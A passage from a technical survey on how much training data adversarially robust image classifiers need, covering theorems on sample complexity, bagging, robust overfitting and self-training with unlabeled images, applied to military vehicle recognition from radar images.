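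One extra step removes the need for more data. Before using the template, the classifier sets every pixel that is zero or more to +1 and every other pixel to −1. If the opponent has moved a pixel from −1 to −0.4, this step moves it back to −1. Thresholding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the robust error equals the standard error, and one example is enough to make both low.

This partly explains why results differ between datasets. Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholding reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Radar and thermal images have many intermediate brightness levels. With a threshold at 128, an opponent who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can push a pixel from 126 to 134 and flip its thresholded value, so thresholding would protect only pixels far from the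 threshold.

### No Free Robustness

In the Gaussian model, the penalty grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert's theorem, which they call No Free Robustness, shows that it can grow exponentially. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

1. Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
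2. One simple rule has 100% standard accuracy on all of them.
3. Whatever the learning method, its robust accuracy after n examples is below 51%, averaged over the family.

The construction needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 200, log₂ n is about 7.6, which rounds up to 8, so 15 features are enough.

Fourteen of the features are strong. Each is +1 or −1 at random, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 possible combinations. A table assigns one of the two labels to each combination, with each label chosen by a coin flip. Each possible table defines one problem in the family. The fifteenth feature is weak. It equals δ times the label (+1 or −1), where δ is a small number such as 0.01.

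The first property holds because a classifier with access to the table can round each strong feature to +1 or −1 and look up the label. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the result. The second property holds because the sign of the weak feature always gives the correct label, so a classifier that uses only this sign is perfect on unaltered data and requires no training.

For the third property, let the opponent set the weak feature to zero, which costs only δ. The classifier now has nothing but the strong features to go on. The 200 training examples have revealed at most 200 of the 16,384 table entries, or 1.2%. For every other combination the label is an independent coin flip, so any answer is right half the time. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the combinations it has seen, its average robust error is at least

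1/2 − n/2^d = 1/2 − 200/32,768 ≈ 49.4%

More data would improve robust accuracy only slowly. A learner that memorizes the table would need about 64,000 examples to reach 99% robust accuracy, since by then only 2% of the combinations would remain unseen. Each additional strong feature doubles this number, so with 30 strong features the learner would need more than 4 billion examples.

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound that is exponential in d as well. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ, which here stands for any margin. Then

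n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations of half that size. The method is to give each input the label of the nearest training example. Because a robust classifier exists, examples of different classes are at least 2δ apart. If a training example lies within δ of a test image, it must have the same label. After a perturbation of δ/2 it is still within 1.5δ, while every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away. To count the training examples, divide the space into boxes with sides of length δ. With 37 times as many examples as boxes, at least 99% of test images will on average fall into a box that already contains a training example.

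With 15 features and δ = 1/4, the formula gives about 40 billion examples. For a 128 × 128 image and a budget of 8/255, it gives a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Nobody could collect that much data for any real problem. The guarantee uses no regularity in the data beyond the gap between classes.

### What carries over to vehicle images

The proofs show that a shortage of data alone can prevent robust classification, even when a robust classifier exists and standard accuracy is excellent. High accuracy on unaltered MSTAR images is therefore no evidence that the training set is large enough for robustness. The proofs do not establish that it is too small, because they do not cover vehicle images. Xiong and colleagues' survey found that most formal results on data and robustness rely on simple artificial distributions with assumptions that real datasets do not meet.

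In the random table in No Free Robustness, the label of one combination gives no information about the label of any other, whereas a tank seen from 31° usually looks like the same tank seen from 30°. A learning method that exploits such regularities can do much better than the average over all tables. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar point about their own lower bound, which might not apply to real images if they have less noise than the images in the model or if the learner already knows something about what the classes look like. For a military vehicle, that knowledge might include its shape and dimensions.

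The weak but perfect feature is more plausible. Prach and Lampert found directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary very little but which still help a standard classifier. In MSTAR, the ground around a vehicle could be such a feature, since Shaya's network could usually identify the vehicle from the ground alone. However, the differences in the ground that identify the vehicle would have to be small enough for an opponent to erase within the budget, which Shaya's experiment did not test.

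In all of these models, every training example is drawn independently from its class. Vehicle datasets break this assumption. The near-duplicate images of a single vehicle in the common MSTAR experiment contain less information about the class than the same number of independent examples would.

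## Proofs that robustness adds no worst-case data cost

The Gaussian model and No Free Robustness each describe a kind of data for which robust learning needs far more examples. Other proofs concern how many examples are enough for a fixed set of candidate classifiers, whatever the data look like. Two papers from August and September 2026 prove that an opponent raises this worst-case number by at most a constant factor.

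### PAC learning and the VC dimension

These proofs use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The sample complexity n is the number of examples needed to achieve a chosen error with confidence 1 − δ for every distribution the examples might come from, including the hardest.

If every possible labeling rule were a candidate, no sample size n would be enough, so the framework fixes a class of classifiers, such as all the settings of one network's weights. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. (In the Gaussian model, d stood for the number of pixels.) For example, d is 1 for the classifiers that answer "T-72" when an image's total brightness exceeds some threshold and "BMP-2" otherwise. One image can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold labels the dimmer of two images "T-72"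 and the brighter one "BMP-2". Templates with one weight per pixel have a VC dimension equal to the number of pixels, which is 16,384 for a 128 × 128 image.

If some classifier in the class makes no errors, which theorists call the realizable case, ordinary learning needs a number of examples of the order of

n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / error

Picking any classifier in the class that fits all the training examples comes close to this rate.

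### A class that robust training cannot learn

The same method can fail under attack. In theory, robust training means picking the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training set, a rule that adversarial training approximates. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension one and proved that this rule fails on it with any number of examples.

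A small version of their construction has 300 T-72 images, so far apart that no input is within the perturbation budget of two of them. The class has one classifier for each choice of 100 images. Each classifier labels all 300 images correctly, but it has a hole near each of its 100 chosen images, which is a single input within the budget that it labels "BMP-2". No two classifiers share a hole, so the VC dimension is 1. To label two inputs in every way, the class would need one classifier with holes at both and another with a hole at only the first, and these two would share a hole.

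Suppose that only 200 of the 300 images ever occur in practice, and the learner has seen 100 of those. One classifier has no holes near any of the 200 images that occur, but the learner can't identify it. The learner can avoid holes near the 100 images it has seen, which puts all 100 holes near the 200 it hasn't. Half of those unseen images occur in practice, so on average 50 holes are near images that occur, and the robust error is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The standard error is zero throughout.

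For a larger training set, a larger class of the same kind causes the same failure. Montasser and colleagues combined all these classes into a single class, still of VC dimension one. Any learner whose output must belong to this class fails on it, whatever the size of the training set.

A learner without that restriction can solve this example by letting three different classifiers vote. No two share a hole, so the majority answers "T-72" everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that some such learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension d and every set of allowed perturbations. But their bound on the number of examples, ignoring logarithms, was of order d · d*/error. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers that gives every possible combination of answers as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, so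 the bound could be exponential in d.

### Voting over robustly trained models

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently removed the exponential factor. Both used bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many models, each on a random part of the data, and combines their answers by vote.

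Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner goes through every possible subset of the training images and picks a classifier with zero robust error on each one. The classifiers then vote on each new input. Since 400 images have 2^400 subsets, a usable version trains on a random selection of subsets, flipping a coin for each image to decide whether to include it. Montasser's version draws each model's training images with replacement, so some appear more than once.

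Another round of voting, over votes built from different amounts of the training data, makes the guarantee hold with probability 1 − δ rather than only on average. The number of examples needed is then of order (d + log(1/δ))/error, the same as without an opponent. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the number is of order (d + log(1/δ))/(excess error)², where the excess is over the error of the best classifier in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that this rate is also the same with and without an opponent, while Montasser's bound for this case has extra logarithmic factors.

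Voting helps because one perturbation has to fool at least half of the models at once, whereas an opponent who faces a single model can look for that model's own weak spot. Montasser showed that the share of models any one perturbation can fool, averaged over images, shrinks roughly as d/n.

### The counting argument

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one training image at a time, build the vote from the rest and attack it on the missing image. An image is hard if the attack finds a perturbation that fools the vote. They claim that at most 60d images are hard, however large the training set.

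Suppose the VC dimension is 1 and there are 60 hard images. For each image, at least half of the models trained without it misclassify its perturbed version. Half of all subsets leave the image out, so at least a quarter of all models make this error. The average model therefore misclassifies at least 15 of the 60 perturbed images, so at least one model in 16 must misclassify 12 or more.

A model trained on an image is correct at all of that image's allowed perturbations. If a model is wrong at a perturbation of each of 12 particular images, the coin flips must have left all 12 out of its training subset, which happens for one subset in 4,096. The share of such models also depends on how many combinations of errors are possible, and a class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most 61 on 60 inputs. Models with that many errors therefore make up at most 61/4,096 of the total, or 1.5%, which is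 less than one in 16. So there can't be 60 hard images.

For larger d, the number of patterns grows only as a power of the number of hard images, while the chance of missing all the relevant images falls exponentially, which gives the limit of 60d. The number of perturbations available to the opponent does not affect the count, because the proof fixes one perturbation per image before counting patterns. A new image from the same distribution as the n training images can be treated as one that was left out, so the expected robust error is at most 60d/(n + 1).

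### How many models must vote

The saving in data can require a great deal of computation. Montasser proved that for every d there are problems where any learner that trains fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 models has at least a 1/3 chance of a robust error above 20%, however many examples it gets. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 models, while a vote of three models is enough in ordinary learning.

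In these problems, a learner with too few models faces two inputs that have opposite correct labels, but each of its models gives the same answer to both. The learner has almost no information about which input is which, so no way of combining the models helps, and the opponent can use whichever input suits it. In general, the learner needs on the order of d* models, where d* is no larger than d for linear classifiers. For templates on 128 × 128 images, the guarantee would still require thousands of models.

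### How both sets of proofs can be right

For templates with 16,384 weights and a target error of 1%, the worst-case number is on the order of 1.6 million examples, with or without an opponent. In the Gaussian model, where the data are much easier, one example gives good standard accuracy, and good robust accuracy takes a constant multiple of √16,384 = 128 examples. An opponent can therefore multiply the data needed for this distribution many times and still leave the total far below the worst case. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro drew this distinction between the worst case and a particular distribution in 2019, and Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat it.

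In No Free Robustness, robust learning needs more data because it needs a larger class of classifiers. In the example with 14 strong features and one weak one, the classifier that reads only the weak feature is accurate but not robust. A class containing just that classifier has VC dimension 0. A class with a robust classifier for every problem in the family has to include every possible table. It can label all 2^14 combinations of strong features in every way, so its VC dimension is at least 16,384. Standard and robust learning have the same worst-case rate within this larger class, but a standard learner can use the small class instead.

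The worst-case number can also be much too high for a particular opponent. In an extreme example from Montasser and colleagues, the opponent can turn any image into any other, so the best a classifier can do is give the same answer every time. One example is enough to choose between the two possible answers, even if the hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension.

### What the bound gives for 200 images per class

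For a training set of 400 images, 200 for each of two vehicle types, the upper bound on the expected robust error is 60d/401, where d is the VC dimension. This is below 50% only if d is 3 or less. For templates on 128 × 128 images, the bound is about 2,450, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 10% would take 9.8 million images. A neural network that can imitate every template has a VC dimension at least as large, so the bound is no more informative for such networks. A real distribution may be far easier than the worst one, so 200 images per class may still be enough. Both 2026 theorems also cover only two classes, while the common MSTAR experiment has ten.

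The counting argument works only if every model is correct at every allowed perturbation of every image it was trained on. PGD can't guarantee this, so an adversarially trained network may still misclassify some allowed perturbations of its own training images. The step from left-out images to new ones also assumes that both come from the same distribution. If all 200 T-72 images show one tank, the guarantee covers only new images of that tank.

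Bagging is easy to try with adversarial training, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether it would improve robust accuracy on new data. With 200 images per class, each model would train on about 100, so the individual models would probably be weaker, and voting would have to gain more accuracy than they lose. Training 25 models this way takes about 12 times the computation of training one on the full set, though they can run in parallel. A fair test would attack the models' averaged scores as well as each model separately. A PGD attack on the vote count would suffer from gradient masking, because the count changes only in jumps.

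### Tolerating a small share of perturbations

Another way to reduce the need for data is to relax the robustness requirement. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as correctly classified if the classifier is wrong on at most a share ρ of random perturbations within the budget. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of them.

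For large images, this relaxed criterion is much weaker than full robustness because random changes mostly cancel out. With an ℓ2 budget and a 128 × 128 image, 99% of random perturbations push the image toward the wrong class by less than about 2% of the budget, measured along the direction that separates the two classes, while an opponent can use the full budget in that direction. For two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues proved that the gap between the best possible standard error and the best possible error under the relaxed criterion shrinks toward zero as the number of pixels grows; under full robustness, the gap remains.

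They also proved that the relaxation can reduce the amount of data needed. For any small share ρ₀, they constructed a class that needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples for full robustness, but only a constant number when ρ is from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. For ρ₀ = 1/1,000, the logarithm is about 10. The result shows only that such classes exist and doesn't estimate the saving for a neural network trained on images.

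Their experiments compared training methods rather than training-set sizes. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Right for at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

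The probabilistic method did best on random perturbations and kept nearly all of the standard accuracy, but the PGD attack fooled the network on more than 99% of the test images. This relaxation may therefore reduce the data needed for robustness to random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an opponent who can compute a perturbation would still defeat the classifier.

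## Experiments on training-set size and robust overfitting

The proofs do not establish how many images a robust classifier of real objects needs. Researchers have studied this by training the same kind of network on smaller and smaller sets of ordinary photographs and comparing how standard and robust accuracy fall. They also found that robust accuracy on new images can get worse as training continues.

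### Training on fewer photographs

Schmidt and colleagues ran the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. They drew random subsets with equal numbers of images from each class and trained networks on each subset with PGD at several budgets. For each subset size, they reported the best accuracy any of these networks reached, with and without a 20-step PGD attack.

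On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more training images than reaching it without an attack. The difference is clearest on SVHN, which is large enough for standard accuracy to stop improving; robust accuracy leveled off only at much larger training sets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was only 47% even with all 50,000 training images, so the experiment doesn't show how many would be enough.

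Prach and Lampert estimated that each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. They could certify accuracy because their networks have a built-in limit on how fast the scores can change. The figures are for an ℓ2 budget of about 0.14, which is less than one brightness level per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. When they shrank the training set, they increased the number of epochs (passes through the training set) in proportion, so that the total amount of training stayed the same. Training longer on the same images helped much less than adding images, and its benefit leveled off.

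With all 50,000 images, certified accuracy was about 62%. If accuracy rises 5 points with each doubling of the training set, 200 images per class would give about 39%, and reaching 90% would take around 2.4 million images in total. Both estimates are rough, because the curve flattens near chance and near 100%. Overfitting may also explain part of the drop in accuracy at small sizes, since training this way on 2,000 images repeats each one 25 times as often as training on 50,000.

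Nobody has fully explained the steady gain per doubling, but Prach and Lampert suggest that it reflects how slowly a training set fills the space of possible images. If CIFAR-10 behaves like data with 28 dimensions, as they estimated, each doubling brings the nearest training image only about 2.4% closer to a new image. They calculate that a classifier relying on only the nearest image would need at least 10³¹ training images to have one within a distance of about 1 of a new image.

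The CIFAR-10 rate may not carry over to military vehicles. A random subset of 200 CIFAR-10 truck images shows about 200 different trucks, whereas all the images in a class of the common MSTAR experiment show the same vehicle. Recognizing that vehicle again could take fewer images than the rate suggests, but extra images of it might hardly help a model recognize others of its type.

### Faint features that robust classifiers cannot use

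Prach and Lampert computed the principal components of the CIFAR-10 images, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They used these to find the faint but useful directions in the dataset, which resemble the weak feature in their theorem. They then removed some components from every image and trained an ordinary network and a certifiably robust one on what was left.

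| Components kept | Share of the variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The faintest 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network correctly classifies 85% of the test images from them. The robust network does no better than guessing, because a small perturbation can overwrite such faint differences. The last row comes closest to the theorem. Removing components 17 to 512 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points and the robust network's by 27, so the robust network relies far more on this middle range.

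The size and design of the networks don't explain the low robust accuracy. After 3,000 epochs without random crops or flips, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert could also train one design to either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing a single number in the loss.

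The same test would be easy to run on MSTAR. Until someone runs it, it is unclear whether radar images of vehicles have a similar split, because speckle adds variation that photographs do not have.

### Robust accuracy that falls during training

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, even after the network has fitted every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD attacks, and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold after epochs 100 and 150.

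Shortly after the first learning-rate reduction, robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Standard accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer tracking only standard accuracy would have missed the problem.

The same thing happened on other datasets:

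| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

These accuracies were measured under PGD, so a stronger attack would probably lower them. The figure for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is less certain than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network on it, and the network's accuracy still varied widely from epoch to epoch at the end.

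The table doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size, because the datasets differ in other ways too. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class. The network trained on it lost about 24% of its best robust accuracy, compared with 14% for CIFAR-10. Having fewer images per class could explain the larger loss, but a hundred classes are also harder to tell apart than ten.

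The drop also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found it mild on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and larger at 8/255, where robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255 and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. They conclude that very large budgets reduce robust overfitting. However, the relative loss was similar at the three budgets from 8/255 up, between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy.

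Using a smaller network does not fix robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled their network's width, its best robust accuracy rose to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy to 51.2%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the drop from best to final accuracy either, and it reduced the best accuracy.

### Why it happens

Some explanations attribute robust overfitting to memorization. To fit an awkward training image, such as a T-72 half hidden by a tree, a network may have to bend its decision boundary around that image and all its allowed perturbations. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies that trace robust overfitting to particular training examples, identified by their loss. Prach and Lampert's networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy, which shows that they can memorize but not that memorization causes the later fall in robust test accuracy.

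Label noise could make memorization harmful. A T-72 image perturbed toward a BMP-2 is still labeled "T-72" with full certainty, although 80% certainty might be more accurate. The network then has to memorize the difference. At the usual perturbation budgets, this noise would affect how certain the label should be rather than which label is right.

Another possible explanation is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The loss on new images is lowest at slightly different weights, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss may give a higher loss on new images. Some remedies therefore penalize sharpness. Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average of the weights over many training steps, has a similar aim.

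Wei and colleagues propose that the network loses features that several classes share. Tracks, for example, distinguish both a T-72 and a BMP-2 from a truck. But on a T-72 image they also raise the score for "BMP-2", which adds to the loss when the label is 100% "T-72". Early in training, the loss is high and tracks help reduce it. Later, the network can lower the training loss further by relying on features that only T-72s have.

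To test this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked test images, then measured how similar these contributions were between classes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) to 0.10 at the end of training. It also fell on CIFAR-100 and in a vision transformer, a different type of network. It barely changed at an attack budget of 2/255, where there was little robust overfitting.

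The correlation suggests that shared features matter, but they can't be the only factor. After ten epochs the similarity was about 0.19, well above its final level, yet robust accuracy was only 36.9%, compared with 42.5% at the end. Soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, kept the similarity nearly constant. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with soft labels, but these labels would also help if label noise caused robust overfitting.

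Their mathematical model offers less support than it seems to. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. They prove that above a certain attack budget, training stops using the shared features, although using them would make the correct class more likely to beat a given rival under attack. But a correct answer requires beating both rivals, and using the shared features can make that less likely. Suppose each feature averages 1 when present, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the budget is 0.4. Giving shared features the same weight as the others raises the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%.

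### When overfitting is benign

Ordinary networks often fit all their training data, including the noise, and still classify new data well. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that it can also happen under attack in a simplified vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one.

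In their data model, one patch contains a fixed signal for the class and the others contain Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the ℓ2 length of the signal, ‖μ‖, divided by the typical length of a noise patch. If SNR² times the number of training images is large enough, and the budget per patch, τ, is small enough compared with ‖μ‖, the robust training loss approaches zero and the robust test error is at most

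exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here d is the number of values in a patch and C is a constant. Without an attack, τ is 0. If the bound on the standard error is 0.03%, a budget of half the signal's length raises the bound to about 14%, because the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its size. At moderate budgets the perturbations also stop the network from learning where to direct its attention. It then behaves like a linear model, and the proof requires more data or a stronger signal.

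A vehicle dataset does not come close to meeting these conditions. Every T-72 image would have to contain exactly the same signal, whereas a real tank looks different from each heading. The proof also requires d to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. For 400 images, ignoring constants and other factors, that is 160,000 values per patch, but an entire 128 × 128 image has only 16,384. The theorem applies only to the error at the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint could have a lower error.

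With noisy labels, fitting the training data too closely guarantees a gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a lower bound for models trained on the squared difference between output and label:

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

The label noise is σ², the training loss without an attack is R, the attack budget is ρ, and L limits how fast the output can change with the input. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 5% of them are wrong at random, σ² is 0.19. A model with R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1 then has a gap of at least 0.15. For the same R and L, the bound is largest when ρ is zero, so the attack does not cause this gap. The bound also concerns loss rather than accuracy, so it does not explain why robust accuracy peaks and then falls.

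### Remedies and their gains

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy by the full 8.2 points. It also led Rice and colleagues to reassess earlier progress, because plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES, a more elaborate method that balances standard against robust error. Both results used the same network design and attack. The TRADES figure also depended on early stopping, and robust accuracy fell to about 49% when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end.

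They then compared early stopping with other remedies, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Two of the others penalize large weights. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy without choosing a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
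| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labeled by a network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping alone gave 53.1% robust accuracy when Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint on separate validation images, and 53.3% when they chose it on the test images. Without early stopping, none of the other remedies did better. Combined with early stopping, mixup added only 0.4 points, while the extra images added 6.5. Even with those images, robust accuracy varied so much late in training that the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

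Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for validation, or 100 per class. That is only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but 100 images would be half of a class that has 200. At Prach and Lampert's rate, halving the training set would lower accuracy by about 5 points, more than half the gain from early stopping on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different networks, attacks and budgets.

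Holding out 20 images per class would leave more for training, but the validation set for ten classes would have only 200 images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Comparing checkpoints on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, so a drop of 8 points would probably be detectable, but the best epoch would be hard to identify.

Vehicle images add a problem that CIFAR-10 doesn't have. A randomly chosen MSTAR validation image usually has a near-duplicate in the training set. Robust accuracy on such images could keep rising while the network memorizes the training images, and early stopping would then come too late. Holding out a whole range of headings, or a second vehicle of the same type, would give a better warning of overfitting, but it would remove views from training that the network needs to learn.

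A developer could instead choose the number of epochs in advance and train on every image. Rice and colleagues tried something similar with a faster form of adversarial training that uses a single attack step. A 50-epoch run, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. With too many epochs, robust overfitting returned. For a rarely imaged vehicle, the developer would probably have to choose the number of epochs from experiments on types with more images, and that number might not suit a smaller training set.

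## Replacing labels with unlabeled images

Rice and colleagues compared additions to adversarial training and found that 500,000 extra images labeled by a network helped most. On photographs, such images can replace most of the human labels that robust training needs, as long as they show the right classes, which is hard to ensure when the target is a rare vehicle.

### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a method with three steps:

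1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Let this classifier name the object in each unlabeled image. Its answers serve as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets, with an adjustable weight on the unlabeled one.

The ordinary classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it sees only unaltered images. For the robust training, Carmon and colleagues used the loss from TRADES, which has a separate term for stability:

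L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of D( p(x), p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, D measures how much the perturbation changes that list, and β sets the weight of the stability term. The label y appears only in the first term.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed a closely related method, unsupervised adversarial training, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* One version uses fixed pseudo-labels. Another applies only the stability term to the unlabeled images, so it needs no pseudo-labels. Combining the two worked best.

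Most errors under attack are failures of stability, in which the attack changes a correct answer. The network from Mądry and colleagues made such errors on 41.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and it was wrong before any attack on only 12.7%. Training a network to keep its answers under attack takes more images, but those images don't need labels.

### One label and six unlabeled images

In the Gaussian model, unlabeled images close the gap between standard and robust learning. In the earlier example, one labeled image was enough for a standard error of about 0.5%, but reaching a robust error of about 1% took six.

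Suppose the learner has one labeled image and six unlabeled ones. The template from the labeled image gives all six the right pseudo-label about 97% of the time. When it does, averaging the six pseudo-labeled images produces the same template as six human labels would, with the same robust error of about 1%. The extra data needed for robustness can therefore be entirely unlabeled.

Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the template but don't ruin it. If a third of the labels are wrong, they cancel out a third that are right, and the signal in the average shrinks to a third of its size. The learner then needs roughly nine times as many images to average out the noise equally well. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training works even when the ordinary classifier is wrong about a third of the time. Their guarantee for self-training requires 72 times as many inputs as the one for labeled data, but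 this factor does not grow with image size.

Images that show neither class increase the data requirement more. If only a share α of the unlabeled images is relevant, training requires 1/α times as many relevant images, and therefore 1/α² times as many images in total. At α = 10%, that is ten times as many relevant images and a hundred times as many overall.

### Results on photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in the collection fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell those classes from everything else and used it to pick 50,000 images per class. They excluded any image close to one in the test set.

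With these 500,000 images, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the labeled images alone. Standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, and certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave a standard accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of zero, so the extra images did not improve robustness without robust training.

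A fifth of the unlabeled images gave about half the gain. When Carmon and colleagues kept the unlabeled images but removed most of the labels, they got higher robust accuracy with 8,000 labels than supervised training did with 50,000.

To find out how much the missing labels cost, both groups also ran experiments in which they hid labels they actually had:

| Experiment | Labeled images | Unlabeled images | Robust accuracy, labeled images only | With unlabeled images added | With those images labeled |
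|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Uesato and colleagues) | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, about 2.6/255 (Uesato and colleagues) | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 4/255 (Carmon and colleagues) | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain was 21.7 points before rounding, which Uesato and colleagues put at over 95% of the improvement that labels would have brought. The accuracies in the table imply slightly less, about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

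The experiments with 4,000 and 1,000 labels used 400 and 100 labeled images per class, similar to the common MSTAR experiment. But Uesato and colleagues set aside another 10,000 training images for validation, which a developer with 200 labeled images of a vehicle could not do. The unlabeled sets also had thousands of images per class, mostly of different objects.

Unlabeled images can also reduce the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which the correct answer follows a staircase. A straight line fits a small sample well, but robust training forces the curve to be flat around each training point, and with only 40 points the resulting staircase is wrong in many places. A thousand unlabeled points mostly removed this disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy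 between ordinary and adversarial training also shrank as the training set grew.

### Wrong labels and images from elsewhere

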